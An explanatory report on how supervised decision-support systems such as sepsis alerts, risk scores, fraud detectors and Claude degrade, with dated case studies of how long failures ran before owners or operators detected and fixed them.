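# Feedback Delay and Self-Correction in Human-Supervised AI Decision Support

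## How supervised decision-support systems work and how they degrade

A decision-support system is software that gives a score, an alert or a recommendation to a person, who then makes the decision. Hospitals use such systems to warn staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Banks use them to flag possibly fraudulent payments, and public agencies use them to score benefit claims by risk. The operator is the person who receives the recommendation and can accept it or decide against it (an override). The owner is the team or organisation that can change, suspend or withdraw the system.

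Lawmakers count on this arrangement to catch mistakes. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, and Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) note in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that many fields now regard such oversight as perhaps the last safeguard. But the safeguard works with a delay, because when a system gets worse, operators keep receiving bad recommendations until someone notices, finds the cause and stops or repairs the system. Self-correction means that the people who run and use the system do this on their own, without a lawsuit or a scandal to force them.

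### From input data to outcome

The Epic Sepsis Model, which the health-records company Epic Systems supplies to hundreds of US hospitals, illustrates how these systems usually work. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covers its second version in 227,091 encounters at four health systems. The software uses data from a patient's electronic record to compute a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. When the score passes a threshold, the software alerts a clinician, who may order blood cultures and antibiotics, look in on the patient, or do nothing. Whether the alert was right depends on what happens to the patient later. The study counted patients as having sepsis if they had a suspected infection along with a marked worsening in a standard score of organ function.

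The operator is meant to filter out the system's bad advice but doesn't catch all of it. Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026), in *From model failure to system harm*, cite a study of 16 Kenyan primary-care clinics where a language model gave clinicians advice. Reviewers found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of 1,469 encounters (7.8%), and 67 of those recommendations appeared in the final notes, so the clinicians stopped fewer than half. A later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure after 14 days. That may mean the bad advice did little damage, or that good advice elsewhere made up for it.

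The owner works outside the sequence. Gaube and colleagues call the operator's part real-time oversight, as when a radiologist corrects an error in one AI-written report before it does harm. The owner's part is systemic oversight, which means tracking performance across many cases and retraining or redesigning the system when performance declines.

Control of a purchased system is usually divided between the vendor, which can rewrite the model, and the hospital, which can switch off the alerts. Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, compare ways of dividing the monitoring between vendor and hospital. A vendor that monitors its own product has a conflict of interest, while a hospital that monitors alone lacks evidence from other sites. The researchers expect most hospitals and vendors to share the work. Sharing can delay repairs, because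 an operator may report a fault to a hospital that then has to wait for the vendor to fix it.

### Ordinary errors, degradation and systems that never worked

Every decision-support system makes errors even when it works as designed. Feng and colleagues give the example of a program that forecasts blood pressure to within 5 mmHg of the true value 95% of the time. The other 5% of its forecasts miss by more even when nothing has gone wrong, which quality-control specialists call common-cause variation. Alert systems can have a far higher usual rate of error. Wong and colleagues found that when the sepsis model's threshold was set to catch 60% of cases, 74% to 87% of the encounters it flagged did not go on to meet the sepsis criteria. A nurse at one of those hospitals therefore learns almost nothing from one more false alert about whether the system has degraded.

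Degradation is a sustained fall in the quality of the recommendations. In a hypothetical hospital, a tool gives 100 recommendations a day, of which 10% are wrong. Then an unnoticed change raises the error rate to 15%. The daily count of errors varies by chance. If the errors are independent, the healthy tool makes 15 or more on about one day in 14, and the degraded tool makes ten or fewer on about one day in ten. One day's count therefore can't reliably show whether the tool has degraded, so staff have to combine counts from many days. In this hospital, they must also wait 14 days to learn whether each recommendation was right.

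Some decision-support systems are faulty from launch. *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, by Wright, Ai and colleagues, describes 68 faults in rule-based alerts at 14 US hospitals and health systems, 37 of which dated from the alert's launch. Learned models can also start out faulty, and several outside evaluations found that the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model predicted sepsis poorly. Monitoring that compares a system with its own past cannot reveal such a fault, because the past was equally bad. Only a test against known outcomes at the site that will use the system can reveal it.

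### What changes when a system gets worse

A model can get worse even if nobody changes it, because it applies patterns from old data to new conditions. An input shift is a change in the cases or data that the system receives. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the Epic model's alerts around each health system's first COVID-19 case. The share of patients who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9% three weeks before that case to 21% three weeks after, although the hospitals held 35% fewer patients.

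The study did not measure whether those alerts were accurate, and sicker patients should trigger more of them. An input shift is therefore a reason to check a model's performance, but it does not prove that performance has degraded. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) reports a clear example involving a model that classifies tumours from tissue images. Images from two outside sites differed greatly from those of the home site, but the model's performance fell substantially at only one.

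A relationship shift is a change in how inputs relate to outcomes, and it can occur while the inputs look the same. Feng and colleagues give the example of a hospital that adopts new guidelines for treating low blood pressure. Patients arrive with the same readings and medication histories as before, but a given history now predicts a different blood pressure later on, so checking the inputs alone will miss the change.

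The outcome can also become rarer or more common, which changes what a given score means. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, studied a score that the US Veterans Health Administration uses to estimate the risk of hospital admission or death within 90 days for more than five million veterans. They looked mainly at the tenth of veterans with the highest scores. In that group, 18.3% were admitted or died in the 2016 data, compared with 14.3% in the 2020 data. The group contained about 48% of all the bad outcomes in both years, so by that measure the score had not got worse. But the outcome had fallen from 3.8% of veterans to 3.0%, which alone would bring 18.3% down to about 14.4%. The recommendations were still worse for a nurse working through the list, because a smaller share of the veterans on it went on to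 be admitted or die.

Technical faults can degrade a decision-support system even when the patients stay the same. Wright and colleagues describe a hospital that sent its imaging orders to an outside service for advice. An interface fault blocked the replies for four days, and the alert went from more than 1,000 firings a day to none, but no user complained. In another case, a laboratory changed the code for a thyroid test from "TSH" to "TSH3". An alert that still looked for the old code then recommended the test for patients who had just had it.

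Vendor updates are harder to trace because the customer may not know about them. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that suppliers of large language models change the model's weights and safety policies while customers go on calling the same service. It cites a 2023 measurement in which the share of GPT-4's generated code that ran as delivered fell from 52% to 10% in three months, with no change of version. *Silent Updates* (2026) warns that the model in the compliance file may differ from the one customers get. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) point out in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* that a system can stay available and return technically valid answers while its predictions deteriorate. A team that monitors only uptime and error messages will not detect the deterioration.

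### Calibration and discrimination

Risk scores are evaluated on calibration and discrimination, and a score can do poorly on one while doing well on the other. Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, about 10% of patients with a score of 0.10 should develop the condition. Discrimination is how well the score ranks cases by risk.

| Score | Patients | Cases the score predicts | Actual cases, year 1 | Actual cases, year 2 |
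|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 100 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.40 | 100 | 40 | 40 | 60 |

The score is perfectly calibrated in year 1. In year 2 it predicts 50 cases, but 80 occur. A hospital that wants an alert for every patient whose risk exceeds 15% now misses the whole lower group, whose real risk is 20%.

The usual measure of discrimination, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), does not show this. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis had a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not, with a tie counting as half. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Year 1 has 50 patients with sepsis and 150 without, which makes 7,500 pairs. The patient with sepsis has the higher score in 3,600 of them and the same score in 3,300, so AUROC is (3,600 + 1,650) / 7,500 = 0.70. The same calculation for year 2 gives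 6,800 / 9,600 = 0.71, a slight improvement in AUROC.

A model's calibration can degrade while its AUROC stays almost unchanged. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) compared four clinical systems before and after they went into use. In the first six months, the AUROC of one system, which predicts whether a patient will deteriorate, barely changed (0.82 to 0.81), but its calibration slope fell from 1.01 to 0.88. A slope of 1 means that the predicted risks are spread as widely as the real ones, and a lower slope means that the high predictions are too high and the low ones too low. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) describes the same pattern in models of acute kidney injury over nine years. An owner who reports only AUROC can therefore overlook degradation that changes who gets an alert. Calculating either measure also requires outcomes, which may arrive late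 or, if treatment prevents the predicted event, never.

### How degradation comes to light, and how long it lasts

People learn that a system has degraded when operators see bad recommendations, when the owner's outcome statistics worsen, or when an outsider such as a patient, auditor or journalist complains. Only the first two can lead to self-correction.

Operators currently detect many of the faults in these systems. Users reported 37 of the 68 faults collected by Wright and colleagues. Analysts found 17 more in records of how often alerts fired and five in the reasons users typed when they overrode an alert. Alert counts are early signals, measurements that may reveal degradation before outcomes are known. The proportions are only a rough guide, because the researchers gathered most cases by asking staff what they remembered, so faults that nobody found are missing. Users were also much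 more likely to report alerts that should not have appeared than to notice missing ones.

An operator's complaint can be enough to make an owner act, though other faults have persisted for years. Wong and colleagues report in their 24-hospital study that the University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, once nurses had complained that there were too many.

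How long a degraded system keeps influencing decisions is its exposure time, which has three parts:

exposure time = outcome lag + detection delay + response time

Outcome lag is the time between a decision and when its correctness can be known. Detection delay is the time between the first usable evidence of degradation and its recognition. Response time is the time between that recognition and when the degraded recommendations stop doing harm. It can extend past the system's shutdown if staff are still acting on scores they already have.

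The first term disappears when operators can see an error at once. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) reproduces the record of a healthy two-month-old boy for whom the system suggested mammograms, Pap smears and cholesterol screening after a software upgrade at a Boston hospital. Users could tell this was wrong without waiting for an outcome, and many reported it immediately. By contrast, operators can't tell just by looking at a sepsis score of 35 that it should have been 20.

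The last term can be long even when the evidence is public. Epic released its revised sepsis model in 2022, after the first version had done badly in outside evaluations. More than 100 health care organisations were still using the original in August 2025, according to the company's count in the 2026 study by Wong and colleagues.

In the hypothetical hospital, the outcome lag is 14 days, the upper end of the range Kopanitsa gives for sepsis labels (3 to 14 days). In that time the degraded tool issues 1,400 recommendations, 210 of them wrong. A healthy tool would have issued 140 wrong ones, so the hospital receives 70 extra wrong recommendations before the first outcome from the degraded period arrives. Each further day of detection or response adds five more, some of which operators will override.

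## How long past failures ran before they were corrected

To estimate how long a degraded system would keep influencing decisions, its owner can start with past failures. For some of these, the main dates are public, so the owner can calculate the exposure time and see which part took longest.

### Dating a failure

A full timeline needs five dates:

- Onset: the first recommendation that the fault made worse.
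- First sign: the first evidence that someone could have used to notice the fault.
- Recognition: the day the owner accepts that the system has got worse. The start of an investigation is often the nearest date on record.
- Cause found: the day someone can explain the fault.
- Fix complete: the day the last degraded recommendation stops doing harm.

The time from a fault's onset to its first sign is the outcome lag, unless an early signal such as an alert count reveals the fault sooner. The time from first sign to recognition is the detection delay. Everything after recognition is response time, which consists of diagnosis until someone finds the cause and repair after that.

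The start date of a failure is easy to get wrong. A 2016 study by Wright and colleagues, from Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, describes an alert about amiodarone, a drug for irregular heartbeat that can disturb the thyroid. The alert reminded clinicians to order a thyroid test for anyone who had taken the drug for at least a year and had not had a test in the past year. In November 2009 the drug's internal code changed from 40 to 7099, but nobody updated the alert. Patients already on the drug kept the old code, so the alert still worked for them. New patients got the new code, but no alert was due for them until they had taken the drug for a year, so the failure began around November 2010. After that, the number of alerts fell slowly as patients with the old code stopped taking the drug.

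In February 2013, the alert failed to appear for several test patients while one of the researchers was demonstrating the software. Staff corrected the rule the next day. The failure had lasted 39 months, counted from the code change, but no patient missed an alert in the first 12, so the exposure time was about 27 months. Nearly all of that was detection delay, because anyone who compared the drug list with the alerts could have seen the gap from the first day.

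Sometimes the records are too poor to give all five dates. At the same hospital, an alert that recommended lead tests for two-year-olds abruptly began firing less often in 2009, then stopped, and started again in 2011. Staff were supposed to log every change, but the log had no entry for that rule since 2006, and a software fault had spoiled the automatic log. The researchers had to retrieve old backup tapes, which showed that someone had added conditions on sex and smoking without specifying any values to match, so the rule could never apply to anyone. Someone later removed the conditions, again without logging the change, and may have done so because they spotted the fault or may have fixed it by accident. The researchers noticed the fault only after the thyroid case had led them to look at other alerts, so the alert was fixed before anyone is recorded as having recognized the fault.

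The researchers also estimated how many alerts each fault had added or suppressed. They fitted a line to the daily counts from normal periods, allowing for growth over time and quiet weekends, and compared the counts during the fault with that line. They estimated that 176,708 lead-test alerts failed to appear over 850 days, as did 9,774 thyroid alerts. Fewer patients were affected, because the same alert can appear each time someone opens a patient's chart.

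### Claude in August and September 2025

The AI company Anthropic has published detailed accounts of two periods in which its Claude language models gave worse results. Claude is a general assistant, but a programmer who asks it for code and decides whether to use that code is in the position of an operator, and Anthropic is the owner.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the earlier decline to three faults in the software that runs the company's models. On August 5 the system began sending some requests for one model, Claude Sonnet 4, to the wrong servers, which were meant for a coming version that could take in much longer texts. At first this affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29 engineers made a routine change to how the system spread its load, which accidentally sent many more requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on August 31,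 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to them.

About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong server. Some were affected much more than others, because once a wrong server had answered a request, the system tended to send that user's follow-up messages there too.

The other two faults began while this one was still running. On August 25 a faulty configuration change on some servers gave a high probability to tokens (the word fragments the model builds text from) that should almost never have appeared. A few users who asked questions in English got answers containing Thai or Chinese characters. Engineers reversed the change on September 2.

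A repair exposed the remaining fault. In December 2024, engineers added a workaround because the software sometimes dropped the most probable next token. On August 26 they removed the workaround and released new code that they believed fixed the cause. But the workaround had also been hiding a different fault in a fast approximate method for finding the most probable tokens. With certain settings, that method sometimes returned completely wrong results, and the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Engineers withdrew the code for one model on September 4. They withdrew it for another on September 12, after noticing that users' complaints about that model matched the same fault.

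Users had started to complain in early August, when the routing fault was the only one of the three active. Anthropic opened an investigation in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. It began releasing the routing fix on September 4, and the fix reached all of Anthropic's own service by September 16 and Amazon's cloud platform by September 18. The routing fault therefore lasted at least 30 days, and about six weeks for the last users to get the fix. Detection took roughly three weeks of that time.

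The engineers write that they found the early complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. This is plausible. If 5% of answers disappoint users on an ordinary day and every misrouted answer was bad, a fault in 0.8% of requests would have raised the share of disappointing answers to only about 5.8%. A fault in 16% of requests would have raised it to about 20%. The complaints were also contradictory, because most users saw no change while a few saw a severe one, and each fault produced different symptoms on different platforms.

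Anthropic's tests did not reveal the decline either, though the company runs benchmarks and safety evaluations and releases changes to small groups first. The engineers say these evaluations missed the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A user watching the work will see such a mistake, but a test that scores only the finished task can miss it. The engineers also admit that they relied too much on noisy evaluations.

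Diagnosis was also slow. Privacy controls limited which conversations engineers could read, especially if users had not submitted them as feedback. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with that day's change to the load, which looked like routine maintenance.

### Claude Code in March and April 2026

Seven months later, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributed another decline to three changes in the programming tool and related products, not to any fault in the models themselves.

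On March 4 Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default "reasoning effort", which controls how long the model works on a problem before it answers, from high to medium, because some users had been waiting so long for answers that the program seemed to have frozen. In internal tests, medium effort had given slightly worse results much faster. Soon after the change, users began to say that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic responded with notices and a more visible setting, but most users stayed on the default, and on April 7 the company went back to high effort. Anthropic had measured the loss of quality beforehand but misjudged how much users would mind. The complaints arrived early, so most of the 34 days went on deciding what to do about them.

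A second change, on March 26, contained a bug. Claude normally keeps its earlier reasoning in the conversation so it can refer back to why it made an edit. To cut costs, engineers wanted to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session idle for more than an hour. Instead, the software cleared it again at every later turn. Claude became forgetful and repeated itself, and some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

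This bug got through human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for a while. Two unrelated experiments also made it harder to reproduce, and one of them suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers who tried the public version did not see it. They needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and released the fix on April 10, after the bug had run for 15 days.

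Anthropic made the last change on April 16, adding an instruction that told Claude to keep its text short, with no more than 25 words between actions. Weeks of internal testing had found no loss of quality. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from Claude's instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20. A drop that small would be hard for users to notice. The change lasted only four days largely because engineers were already looking for the cause of earlier complaints.

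Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March but again had trouble distinguishing them from ordinary variation. Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague, general decline. Some staff used a different version of the program from the one customers had, and the company has since promised that more staff will use the customer version.

After the 2025 faults, Anthropic said it would build more sensitive evaluations and run them continuously on the systems its customers use. Those measures may have helped with server faults, but the 2026 faults arose in the settings and instructions around the model, and users again drew attention to them. Both accounts come from Anthropic, which has the logs an outsider would need to date the faults but also has an interest in how people see its failures.

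### Thefts that the software missed at Erlanger

When a system fails to raise an alarm, the operator has nothing to override. CBS News' *At a Tennessee hospital, a nurse stole fentanyl and AI missed it* describes a case at Erlanger Baroness, a Chattanooga hospital that used Sentri7, AI-based software that monitors medication and flags signs of missing drugs for staff to investigate.

In March 2025 a nurse anaesthetist began taking fentanyl left over from operations, once or twice a week at first and daily by June. Around June 30, co-workers in the surgery centre reported that the nurse was slurring words, swaying and struggling to stay awake. The nurse failed a drug test and lost the job. The hospital then audited the nurse's records for those four months and found about five times when Sentri7 had not flagged missing drugs, along with other discrepancies it should have flagged.

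Detection therefore took up to four months, depending on when the first discrepancy entered the records. The delay ended because the nurse became visibly ill at work, not because of the software. Co-workers would have had no such sign if the nurse had been selling the fentanyl.

Nobody has publicly established the cause. The state nursing board wrote that the software was in an "initial learning phase", but an executive at Wolters Kluwer, which makes it, said it has no such phase. A pharmacist at Johns Hopkins suggested this kind of software works less well in operating rooms, where staff dispense and record drugs differently. One consultant suspected user error. The software may never have been able to catch thefts like these at Erlanger, in which case the fault was there from launch. There is no public date for a fix.

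The product had looked much better in an earlier test. In 2022 researchers ran it on two years of data from ten hospitals, in which 22 nurses were already known to have stolen drugs. It identified all 22, between a week and a year and a half sooner than people had. The lead author worked for the company that then owned the product. More fundamentally, people had eventually caught all 22 nurses, so the test could not measure how often the software misses thieves whom nobody has caught.

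### Older failures in rules and scoring formulas

Most of the older cases with usable dates involve hand-written rules or fixed formulas, and none of the systems below was AI in the current sense. These cases still help estimate delays, because operators receive an alert or a score in the same way whatever produced it.

Two more alert faults at the Boston hospital were rule-based and easy to see. One was the fault that made the system suggest mammograms for a baby boy after an upgrade. Wright and colleagues counted 1,240,017 alerts during that fault, compared with the 380,835 their model predicted. Staff fixed it within a few days. The other began in 2012, when a database problem at an outside drug classification service left the hospital's software unable to recognise aspirin and similar drugs. The software then urged clinicians to prescribe them for heart patients who were already taking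 them. Users reported this almost at once too, but the fault lasted 19 days because several teams had to work out where it came from.

In the United Kingdom, a fault in a heart-risk calculator went uncorrected for about seven years. The calculator used QRISK2, a statistical formula that estimates a person's chance of a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years. General practitioners (GPs) use it to help decide who should take statins. TPP, the company behind the patient-record software SystmOne, had wrongly matched codes in patients' records to the formula's inputs, though the formula itself was sound. Pulse, a magazine for GPs, explained that doctors avoided the error if they cleared the form and typed in the data by hand.

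TPP dated some of the faults in its QRisk2 calculator to 2009. Pulse's *Practices blocked from using CV risk tool on IT system following errors* reports that, according to GP leaders, pop-up messages had warned of possible inaccuracy for some months before TPP acted. On April 29, 2016, practices learned the scale of the problem and received lists of patients who might have had the wrong treatment. The calculator stayed in use for about two more weeks, until TPP disabled it on the instructions of the medicines regulator, the MHRA (2016). The MHRA's investigation was public by May 12, according to Digital Health's *MHRA issues alert over QRisk2 calculator in TPP* (2016), and the MHRA had confirmed a fix by June 9.

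The response therefore took months even after the vendor knew something was wrong. Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* reports TPP's estimate that the error affected 260,000 to 270,000 patients, or about 100 in each of 2,600 practices. Over seven years, that is about 14 patients a year in each practice, and their scores were only somewhat too high or too low, so no single GP was likely to notice. The regulator judged the overall risk to patients to be low.

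Michigan's MiDAS system was a different sort of failure because it ran without an operator for most of the time it was in use. From October 2013, the state's unemployment agency used this automated, rule-based system to accuse claimants of fraud without staff review. *The Guardian*'s *Inside Michigan's faulty unemployment system that hit thousands with fraud* found that accusations of fraud rose immediately. The agency had bought the system partly to find more fraud, so it had little reason to take that rise as a sign of a fault.

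After federal officials, including Congressman Sander Levin, raised concerns, the state reviewed 22,427 cases, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017) reports that the state's first review found 93% of the accusations it examined were wrong. In August 2015, 22 months after the start, the agency began requiring trained staff to review every potential fraud case. When it settled a lawsuit in February 2017, staff were still reviewing about 50,000 old cases affecting about 40,000 people, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency. About 3,000 of the accused later received a $20 million settlement in a separate class action, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024).

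Appeals could have exposed the errors much sooner. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) cites the state auditor's finding that only 8% of appeals upheld the fraud determination. But the auditor also found that in 2014 the agency had not given the accused proper notice, so they could not appeal in time.

Equifax, a US credit-reporting company, corrected its 2022 fault much faster. On March 17 a code change caused some credit-scoring formulas to use a fixed date instead of the current one, which distorted inputs such as how recently someone had paid late. The company opened an investigation on March 22, partly fixed the fault on April 6 and finished on April 8. Detection took at most five of the 22 days, and the response took the other 17. The dates come from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Assurance of Voluntary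 Compliance* (2024), a settlement in which Equifax denied wrongdoing. The settlement does not record what prompted the investigation.

Lenders had meanwhile used the wrong scores. The federal consumer-finance regulator, the CFPB (2025), found that more than 600,000 people had received scores at least 10 points too low, and traced the fault to test code that had got into the live system. Equifax posted a statement about the error on August 2, nearly four months after the repair and shortly after *The Wall Street Journal*, citing bank executives, had reported the wrong scores. The statement gave April 6 as the date of the fix, which leaves out the last two days of the error (Equifax, 2022). Fortune (2022) reported the company's view that only a small number of people might have received a different credit decision.

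### Days, weeks and years

The table puts eight of these failures side by side. It gives a range or an approximate date where the record has nothing better.

| Failure and type of system | Onset | First sign | Recognition | Cause found | Fix complete, and total time | Revealed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude routing fault (AI) | Aug 5, 2025 | Early August | Late August | By Sept 4 | Sept 4 to 16 on Anthropic's own service; 30 to 42 days | Users |
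| Claude Code reasoning bug (AI) | Mar 26, 2026 | No date | No date | By Apr 10 | Apr 10; 15 days | Users |
| Missed thefts at Erlanger (AI) | March 2025 | March to June | About June 30 | Disputed | No public date; thefts lasted about 4 months | Co-workers |
| Thyroid alert (rules) | About Nov 2010 | About Nov 2010 | Feb 2013 | Feb 2013 | The next day; about 27 months | A chance demonstration |
| Aspirin alert (rules) | 2012 | Almost at once | No date | Within 19 days | 19 days | Users |
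| QRISK2 in SystmOne (statistical formula) | 2009 | No date | Months before Apr 29, 2016 | By June 9, 2016 | Disabled mid-May, fixed by June 9; about 7 years | TPP's warnings to GPs |
| MiDAS (rules) | Oct 2013 | Soon after launch | By Aug 2015 | No date | Aug 2015, with old cases still under review in 2017; 22 months | Federal officials and the press |
| Equifax scores (statistical formulas) | Mar 17, 2022 | By Mar 22 | Mar 22 | By Apr 8 | Apr 8; 22 days | Equifax |

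Most of the failures that ended in days or weeks followed a recent change that the owner had made and could reverse. Many also produced output that users could see was wrong, such as an aspirin alert for a patient already on aspirin. The systems had many users, who could complain to the people running them. Correction was not always quick even when all these conditions were met, as when Claude Code stayed on medium effort for 34 days. But none of the failures that lasted for years met all of them. The thyroid and lead alerts stopped firing, the errors in QRISK2 were too small and scattered to notice, and the people accused through MiDAS had poor access to the agency.

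The cases also differ in where the time went. In the aspirin and Equifax cases, the owner had evidence within days and spent most of the exposure time on diagnosis and repair. For the thyroid alert, detection took about 27 months and the repair took one day. An owner who learns only from the fast cases may focus on quicker repairs when the greater danger is a fault that nobody reports. QRISK2 and MiDAS do not fit either pattern neatly, since some evidence was available well before anyone stopped the harm.

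An alert that stops firing can be caught within days. The imaging alert in the 2018 collection by Wright and colleagues was silent for only four days before automated monitoring caught it. The lead alert should have fired about 208 times a day, but nobody was monitoring its count, so it could stay broken for 850 days. Two cases from different hospitals do not prove that the monitoring made the difference, and the imaging alert's drop from more than 1,000 alerts a day to none was easier to spot than a drop from 208. But users complained about neither failure, so monitoring was the most likely way for anyone to notice.

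### Failures nobody found

These durations come only from failures that somebody discovered. Suppose ten alerts break on the same day, and staff notice four within a week and the other six after five years. An investigator who counts the known faults after two years would find only those four, each lasting a week or less, although most of the ten last five years.

This affects recent cases most. A fault that began in January 2026 can be in the record by December only if it came to light within eleven months. The AI failures in the table are all recent and short, while the older failures of rules and formulas include several long ones, but this doesn't show that AI systems get corrected faster. Reuters reported in 2026 on a count of 60 AI-based medical devices in the United States with 182 recalls between them, 43% of which came less than a year after authorisation. The number of AI-based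 medical devices has doubled since 2022, so many are too new to have had a late recall, which pushes up the share of early ones.

Some failures are found only by luck. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes an alert that recommends help with quitting smoking unless the patient already takes a drug for that purpose. One such drug, varenicline, came out as a nasal spray for dry eyes in 2021. The software counted the spray as treatment for smoking, so the alert stopped appearing for smokers who used it. One of the researchers happened to see a Facebook advertisement for the spray and thought to check.

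Faults can also stay unrecorded after someone finds them. According to CBS News, US hospitals have no duty to report malfunctions of drug-theft software to anyone, and the Erlanger case became public only because Tennessee routinely publishes disciplinary orders against nurses. A team that fixes a fault within an hour also has little reason to publish anything. The public record therefore underrepresents both hidden and very brief failures, so an owner cannot use it to work out how long the average failure lasts.

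The doctors who manage hospital information systems seem aware of the problem. Wright and colleagues surveyed 29 of them, a small sample not meant to be representative. Twenty-four had learned of malfunctions from users, and only six from reports on how the alerts were performing. Eighteen had little or no confidence that their procedures would prevent or catch every malfunction before it reached users. Two said that their hospital had never had a malfunction, though some may have gone undetected.

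The Boston researchers reduced this bias at their own hospital by graphing how often each of the 201 active alerts had fired over time and looking for odd patterns, whether or not anyone had complained. They found the lead alert this way. Such graphs can reveal an alert that stops abruptly, but the thyroid alert faded so gradually that its graph showed little sign of a problem.

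## Estimating what operators will notice

Users were the first to spot several of the failures above, including both declines in Claude. Operators might also raise the alarm, but that depends on how many bad recommendations they notice and what they do next.

### Overriding, recognising and reporting

An operator who gets a bad recommendation can override it, which protects that one case. They can also recognise a pattern, concluding that the system has got worse, not just that it made a mistake. And they can report the problem to someone who can investigate the system or switch it off.

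People often notice an error without suspecting a fault in the system, or suspect a fault without reporting it. A nurse can dismiss a false sepsis alert as routine, because most sepsis alerts are false even when the system works as designed. Another nurse may decide that the alerts have become useless and ignore them for months without telling anyone, so the other nurses go on following them.

Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight from systemic oversight. Reporting links the two because it lets operators pass a pattern of errors on to the people who can have the system retrained.

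A calculation for the hypothetical hospital shows how much depends on reporting. Suppose ten operators share the tool's 100 recommendations a day, and each notices 40% of the wrong ones they see, about the share that clinicians stopped in the Kenyan clinics. The table compares the 20 days before the degradation with the 20 days after it.

| In 20 days | Healthy tool (10% wrong) | Degraded tool (15% wrong) |
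|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 200 | 300 |
| Errors that one operator notices | 8 | 12 |
| Errors that all ten operators notice | 80 | 120 |
| Reports, if operators report one error in 20 | 4 | 6 |
| Reports, if operators report half | 40 | 60 |

If the errors are independent, an operator with a healthy tool would still notice 12 or more in about one of every nine 20-day periods. Even an operator who kept a perfect count would have only weak evidence that anything had changed. The ten operators together would have strong evidence, because with a healthy tool they would almost never notice as many as 120 errors. But if they report only one in 20 of the errors they notice, the owner gets six reports instead of four and has no reason to act.

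### How people respond when advice gets worse

Experiments can show how quickly people adjust to worse advice, because the researchers control when the decline begins. Chong, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Human confidence in artificial intelligence and in themselves*, studied chess players who had help from an AI. In their dataset, *Experimental data on trial-by-trial AI assistance, feedback, human confidence and decisions* (2022), 100 people solved 30 puzzles each. For every puzzle, they chose a move, saw the AI's suggestion, made a final choice and got feedback. In one group, 80% of the AI's suggestions were right for the first 20 puzzles and 20% for the last ten. The other group had the poor AI first.

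Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, reanalysed the data. In the group whose AI got worse, 69.6% of final moves were good in puzzles 11 to 20. The share fell to 20.8% in the next five puzzles, almost what the players would have scored by accepting every suggestion, and recovered to only 32.8% in the last five. Of the 48 players Liu could compare with their own earlier results, only four got back to 90% of their previous level. The moves players chose before seeing the AI's suggestion showed no similar drop, so they had not become worse at chess.

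These conditions were unusually good for noticing a problem. The AI's accuracy fell by 60 percentage points, and players learned their result after each puzzle. Ten puzzles is a short time, so the players might have recovered further with more practice. But operators in the hypothetical hospital have much less information, because their tool's accuracy falls by only five points and they wait 14 days for each outcome.

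Chong and colleagues offer an explanation for the slow adjustment. Players accepted or rejected suggestions mainly based on their confidence in themselves, not in the AI. When things went badly, they often blamed themselves, so they kept relying on a poor adviser. An operator who makes this mistake has no reason to report the system.

*Interacting with fallible AI* (2025), a study from Paderborn University, gives some idea of how far the quality of advice must fall before people react. In the study, 61 students in a laboratory and 70 people online either sorted images of geometric shapes into two types or judged whether pictures were real or AI-generated. Everyone did the task alone and then, at least a day later in the laboratory version, did it again with advice that supposedly came from an AI. The advice was right about 90% of the time for three blocks of 24 images, then 75%, 60% and 45%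 of the time in successive blocks, before returning to 90%.

Participants' reported trust in the advice barely changed when its accuracy fell from 90% to 75% of images, although errors had more than doubled. Trust dropped only after accuracy had fallen further. The researchers asked about trust after every second block, so they could not tell whether it dropped at 60% accuracy or only at 45%. (The paper's abstract describes a rise in trust, but its results and discussion both describe a fall.)

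Participants also became worse at telling the two kinds of image apart. Their d′, a measure of this ability that is zero for someone who is guessing, fell from 2.0 to about 1.3 or 1.4 while the advice was bad and returned to 2.0 when the advice improved. Trust did not recover in the same way, although participants went on using the advice. A supervisor who surveys staff about their trust in a tool could therefore miss a moderate decline, and could also find distrust that lasts after the tool is repaired.

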